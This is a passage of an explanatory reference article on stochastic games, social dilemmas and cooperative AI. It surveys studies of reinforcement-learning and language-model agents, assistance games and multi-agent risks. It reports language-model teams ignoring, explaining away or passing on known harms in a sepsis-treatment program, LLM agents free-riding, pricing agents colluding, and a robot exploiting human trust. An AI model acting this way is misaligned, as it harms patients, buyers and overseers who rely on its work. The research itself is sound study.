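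In their experiments, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by training environment rather than by threshold, taking cooperators from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from environments with scarce apples and long removals. They then played the two groups against each other at every setting. The groups may therefore differ in more than aggression. Where apples are scarce, only the defectors are in familiar conditions, which could account for part of the gap between T and R.

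The agents also do not reason about one another's learning, so an agent that attacks does not take into account that it may be teaching its rival to attack back. Leibo and colleagues accept this as a form of bounded rationality and reply that they aim to describe what agents do under a given learning rule, not what they should do. This fairly answers the complaint about independent learning, though it limits the findings to agents that learn in this way. It does not solve the problem with the labels, because describing when agents defect still requires a sound way to recognise defection.

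### More than two players

With five players, a table of cooperate-or-defect choices has 32 cells. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with a Schelling diagram, which has two curves. One curve, C(x), is the average payoff to a cooperator when x of the other players cooperate, and the other, D(x), is the payoff to a defector in the same position. A game with N players is a sequential social dilemma if:

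- C(N − 1) > D(0), so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear) or when x is large (greed), or both.

The paper's notation counts all cooperators, including the player in question. Its second condition uses the average payoff of cooperators when there are none, but the curves show that the comparison is with a lone cooperator.

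Hughes and colleagues applied the definition to two games that later researchers have used heavily. In Cleanup, apples grow only if players leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch stripped of apples never recovers. To get clear cases of cooperation and defection, they restricted what some agents could do. Cooperators in Harvest could not pick apples where few were left. Defectors in Cleanup could not clean, and the other agents received a small group reward that encouraged them to clean. The researchers still chose the labels, but these restrictions made the difference between the groups explicit. People face the same incentives in Clean Up, as later versions spell it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) shows this with a diagram drawn from their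 play, which passes a statistical test of the definition.

A Schelling diagram shows how many players cooperate but not who helps whom. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which A can help only B, B only C, and C only A. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails in these games because B cannot repay A directly.

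### Changing the incentives

Standard learners did badly as a group in both Cleanup and Harvest. Hughes and colleagues gave agents an extra penalty for inequality, with separate weights for earning less and earning more than others. In Harvest, the penalty for earning less raised the group's return even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent used a fining beam to punish the others for over-harvesting. In Cleanup, the penalty for earning more worked better, but only when enough agents had it.

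Other methods let agents reward or penalise each other. In one, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents), each agent learns what incentives to give. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that LIO produced cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma but lost it when they rescaled the payoffs without changing the dilemma. Their method, DRIVE, computes the incentives instead of learning them. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and both sides adjust the rewards they learn from.

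With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, a defector who repeatedly exploits a cooperator reports 4. The cooperator, who has been getting 0, replies with −4. The defector's adjusted reward is 4 − 4 = 0 and the cooperator's is 0 + 4 = 4, which swaps T and S. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, since it earns 3 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 4 rather than 1 against a defector. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change this result.

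Altmann and colleagues proved this for the two-player matrix game. For larger games, the evidence for cooperation comes from experiments, with 20 runs of each method. In a 12-agent version of Harvest, when rewards stayed the same, an older method with fixed incentives did slightly better than DRIVE, and both did better than the other methods. When the scale of the rewards changed during training, DRIVE largely kept its level of cooperation, while the older method usually lost it. But DRIVE needs agents to report truthfully and to train on the adjusted rewards. An agent that sends false replies can impose undeserved penalties on others.

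### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may fail to do so with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents Melting Pot, a test suite built to measure this. Each test begins with a "substrate", which the paper defines as a partially observable general-sum Markov game, citing Shapley and Littman. Agents can train on the substrate without limit. The test then adds a "background population" of trained agents they have never met.

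No player learns during the test, so the background players' policies are fixed and become part of the environment. Unlike the 2017 agents, players may use everything they have observed so far, which makes reciprocity possible. The newcomers are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. A third kind of test fills every position with copies of one policy to see what happens when everyone behaves that way.

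The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 test scenarios. Melting Pot 2.0 has 50 environments and over 256 scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023). In early results, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own rewards. A high group score in training is therefore weak evidence that agents can cooperate more widely.

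### Language-model agents

Language models can play these games without being trained on them. A model can, for example, write a program that controls the players. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used this approach for Gathering and Cleanup, with all ten agents running the same program. In Cleanup, the best set-up earned the group an average of 2.75 per step, against −0.16 for a Q-learner. But agents that share a program cannot choose to free-ride on each other. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) therefore describes cooperation in such work as the outcome of joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

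Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, instead controlled each of five agents with separate calls to a language model and told each agent that only its own score counted. In their versions of Clean Up and Harvest, the agents must work out hidden rules, such as which tools clear which waste. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps, and agents can keep notes from one trial to the next. The researchers ran three episodes of each game with each of eight models.

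In the cleaning game, nearly every team left the cleaning to fewer agents as the trials went on. This could be a sensible division of labour or free-riding, so Guo and colleagues also measured each team's total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earned well. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

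In the harvesting game, every team eventually ate the last apple. Claude Opus 5.5 agents averaged 13.5 points, GPT-6-Sol agents 10.2, and the rest between 8.3 and 9.3. The Claude teams kept their orchards alive longest in the second trial. Although memory can in theory make cooperation possible, from the third trial on almost all of their agents used it to record that there was no point in holding back, because others would take the apples anyway.

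When five different models played together, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the harvesting game, it stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard died as quickly as it had with the weaker models.

The incentives may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams by prompting GPT-6-Luna agents to care either about the group or only about themselves. The harvesting game had both greed and fear, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The cleaning game had greed but no fear, like Chicken, because if nobody else cleans, an agent is better off cleaning than going without apples. These diagrams come from one model and three episodes for each mix of roles, so they are only a rough guide to the incentives other models face.

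Cooperation among copies of one model may also have little to do with incentives. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to reach a common target of 120, giving 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If they fall short, then with probability p a catastrophe wipes out whatever they have kept. Each player keeps 20 for certain if everyone gives 20, and 40(1 − p) on average if nobody gives anything, so the group gains from reaching the target only if p is above 1/2.

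Yet four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk. At zero risk, when a contribution is simply a loss, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, but the other four averaged between 18.0 and 37.4 units. When the prompt stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered, three of those four cut their zero-risk contributions to below 5 units, while Grok 4.20 still gave 36.7.

Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, usually by giving exactly 2 per player per round, which left no margin if any player gave less. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which tends to give nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

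## How cooperative AI and multi-agent safety use the model

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field and defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its eight authors included Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, who led the experiments on Gathering and Cleanup. The definition covers agents that cooperate and also tools, such as machine translation, that help people cooperate.

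### The 2020 agenda

Dafoe and colleagues order situations by how far the players' interests agree, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. Cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, which they argue is rare. If two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games. In the overwhelming majority of these, the players share some interests. A third player makes pure conflict rarer still, since two of the three can usually gain by joining forces against the other.

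Many of the best-known successes of multi-agent AI came in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. To measure how much attention different fields gave to pure conflict, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations to them. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work went to pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They acknowledge that keywords are a rough proxy. The figures suggest that machine learning gave pure conflict more attention than neighbouring fields did, but most of its multi-agent citations still went to other work. The likely reason for the extra attention is that two-player zero-sum games are much easier to solve.

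The agenda also distinguishes two kinds of coordination. "Vertical" coordination is between a human and the AI system that works for them, with the human's wishes taking priority. This is the subject of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. "Horizontal" coordination is between two or more principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf agents act), all of whose preferences count. Dafoe and colleagues make horizontal coordination central to cooperative AI, which takes the agents' basic preferences as given. If alignment succeeds, a human and their AI have a pure common interest, but two such pairs may still have conflicting interests.

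Most of the paper concerns four capabilities that help agents cooperate, and a small game illustrates the need for each.

The first topic is understanding. In the paper's example, two researchers each choose between two problems. The first researcher wants to work on the first problem in any case, while the second is happy with either as long as they collaborate. With the paper's payoffs, the second researcher should choose the first problem only if at least 52% sure that the colleague will. If the second researcher doesn't know the colleague's preferences, the two can therefore fail to collaborate.

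In a Stag Hunt, both players may know all the payoffs and still fail to hunt stag together, because both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. Communication helps because a player who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag.

Talking is less useful in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve and may pretend not to hear. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other's best option is to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can solve the problem by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does.

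Institutions, the fourth capability, include norms and conventions as well as laws. They can link a game to other games or change its payoffs. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 0.5 whatever the other player does, so a fine of more than 0.5 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice.

### How far the agenda uses stochastic games

All of these illustrations are matrix games. The paper's main text does not use the terms "stochastic game" or "Markov game", but it does mention tit-for-tat in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a stochastic game with one state. Dafoe and colleagues also cite learning research that uses games with many states, including the 2017 paper on sequential social dilemmas and later experiments on norms in grid worlds.

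Dafoe and colleagues' reference list has no entry for Littman, and its one entry for Shapley is "A value for n-person games", which was published in 1953, the same year as "Stochastic Games". That paper introduced the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group earns. Each member receives the amount they add to the group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. If A alone earns 2, B alone earns nothing and together they earn 6, then A adds 2 by joining first and 6 by joining second, so A receives 4 and B receives the other 2. Dafoe and colleagues cite the rule in a passage on fair division, and it does not involve states or transitions.

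The agenda therefore does not depend on Shapley's theorem, but its four capabilities can be mapped onto the parts of a stochastic game. The mapping below is this reference's own, not Dafoe and colleagues'.

| Capability | What it changes in a stochastic game |
|---|---|
| Understanding | A player's estimates of the others' rewards and policies. The game itself stays the same. |
| Communication | The available actions. Players can also send messages, which others observe but which have no direct effect on rewards or transitions. |
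| Commitment | The available policies. A player rules some out, or attaches a penalty to them. |
| Institutions | The rewards or transition probabilities, or which equilibrium the players expect. |

The categories overlap, because a penalty that a player accepts voluntarily and a fine that a government imposes both change rewards. DRIVE, in which agents exchange reports and adjust each other's rewards, combines communication with an institution.

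The mapping also shows details that a matrix game leaves out. A player with a stationary policy cannot act on a message more than one step later unless the state includes a record of it. When players move simultaneously, a player cannot carry out "I cooperate if you do" through its policy alone, because it has not yet seen the other's action. It needs a device that acts on both choices, or a later round in which to respond.

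An agent can improve its estimates without anyone's permission, but changing everyone's rewards usually takes authority or agreement. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Dafoe and colleagues cite, conjectures that changing the game is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

### Assistance games

Alignment researchers had already used the model literally, for vertical coordination. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a "two-player Markov game with identical payoffs" between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Their shared reward depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. θ is drawn at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value.

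Assistance games were a response to two weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person act and infers their reward function. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might learn to seek coffee for itself instead of getting coffee for the human. The method also assumes that the person acts efficiently, which is often a poor way to teach. In an assistance game, the robot earns reward only by serving the human's aims. The human has a reason to teach the robot, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" to this incentive.

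Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.49 and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 1/2 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot infers that the two kinds are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 4.1 more than 90 staples.

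Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human policy of acting as if the robot were absent is not always part of an optimal pair of policies. They also proved that finding an optimal pair reduces to a single-agent problem with hidden information. Cooperative games in which each player has private observations are usually far harder, but here θ is the only private information. The robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

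These results describe the best the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave aside what happens when there are several optimal policy pairs and the human and robot choose policies from different pairs. This equilibrium selection problem can arise even though the two share a reward.

Later work relaxed other assumptions. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied an agent that does not know the joint reward and whose partner may act suboptimally. They found that the agent can learn the reward efficiently when its policies strongly affect the transitions. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) drops the assumption of a shared reward. In its two-player Markov game, the robot knows both players' objectives and the human knows only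 their own, so the robot does not necessarily gain by being open. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested an extension to several humans with competing objectives, which would require horizontal as well as vertical coordination.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents that serve different people bring risks that alignment alone does not remove. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways groups of agents can fail into three types, according to the agents' goals and what people want the system to do.

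Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. In the model, it occurs when players with a shared reward choose incompatible policies, or settle on a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. Hammond and colleagues also list credit assignment as a cause, because when everyone receives the same reward, an agent may be unable to tell what its own actions contributed.

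Conflict is the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. It includes social dilemmas, extortion and military confrontation. If several countries fish the same waters, their agents may destroy the fish stock even if each agent is perfectly faithful to its own country. Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough when the principals' interests diverge.

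Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high. Two sellers who both resist undercutting each other have solved their Prisoner's Dilemma, and this outcome would count as a success in a game with only the sellers as players. The harm to buyers appears only if the modeller includes them as players or measures their welfare separately. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that better cooperation within a group can harm those outside it.

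### Teams of aligned agents

Miscoordination can occur even when all the agents want the same thing. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single language-model agent with teams of agents that shared a goal. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

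No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose a compromise. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coders, who could not message each other. All nine ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

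Team safety showed no clear trend with capability across the tasks. Greater capability seems to make teams less safe on this task, but in a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade off views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on a different task.

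Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to test the whole program. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team after the researchers adjusted for the model used. The difference fell by 84%, to 3.9 points, when they also adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

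Nobody assigned those behaviours at random, so this is a statistical association. It was weaker on the recommender task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Changing how the teams worked provides better evidence. In the most reliable remedy, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and wrote a safety specification for everyone. This brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task with all five models, but only partly closed the gap on the recommender task with Opus 4.6. Having coders review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on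 that task.

A game with a shared reward can explain part of this. Suppose that eight coders share a reward of 10 if at least one of them tests the whole system, minus 1 for each coder who does. The best outcome is for exactly one to test, which gives a reward of 9. There are eight such equilibria, one for each coder, and the game gives no basis for choosing among them. In the equilibrium where all eight follow the same rule, each tests with probability 0.28. On average more than two coders test, yet about 7% of the time nobody does, and the expected reward is only about 7. Appointing a safety lead selects one of the better equilibria, but telling everyone that they are responsible does not, because it leaves them all in the same position.

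An agent that maximised the shared reward would fix any harmful fault it found or make sure that someone else did, so the game does not explain why an agent would leave a known fault alone. Agents that share all their information could copy what a single agent would have done. A large gap between the group and a single agent therefore means that the group's agents lacked information, failed to coordinate or were not maximising the shared reward.

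Each agent in the experiment had instructions about its own part of the work, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that keeping to that part can be a sensible way to follow instructions. A modeller could represent this by rewarding each coder separately for finishing its part, but the game would then no longer be one of pure common interest. Any reward function also has to specify how much to give up to catch another case of sepsis, which the instructions did not. The safety document seems to have worked mainly by changing how the agents made that trade-off. It raised the safety score without making them test more or discover more harm.

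### Taking the game as given

A stochastic game starts from a list of players, their possible actions and their rewards, but much safety research is about situations in which these are unknown. Developers do not know exactly what goals a trained model is pursuing. Dafoe and colleagues note that learning algorithms often find solutions nobody expected, which a modeller could easily omit from the list of actions. The list of players may also be wrong. Hammond and colleagues warn of "emergent agency", in which a group of harmless systems acquires goals or capabilities that none of its members has. It is also unclear whether nine copies of one model are better described as nine players or as one.

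The usual defence of formal models is that they make researchers state such assumptions, which others can then test or change. Assistance games support this defence, because the original version assumes a shared reward and a human who acts optimally, and later researchers could change one of these assumptions and work out the consequences. The original game also shows that a model can include uncertainty about rewards. But the modeller still chooses the set of possible values of θ, and if the human's real preferences lie outside that set, the robot can't learn them however much the human teaches it.

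An explicit assumption is testable only if it can be checked against something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. If a coder ignores a fault and the modeller then concludes that its reward must not have included safety, the model fits the behaviour but did not predict it. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided this circularity by reading the agents' transcripts and changing who was responsible for what. They did not use a formal game, and they treated game-theoretic research on cooperation as a separate line of work.

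The objection is therefore strongest for vertical coordination, where the main difficulty is finding out what an agent is pursuing. It is weaker for horizontal problems such as fishing quotas or pricing, where researchers can often measure the payoffs independently but do not yet know how agents will act on them.
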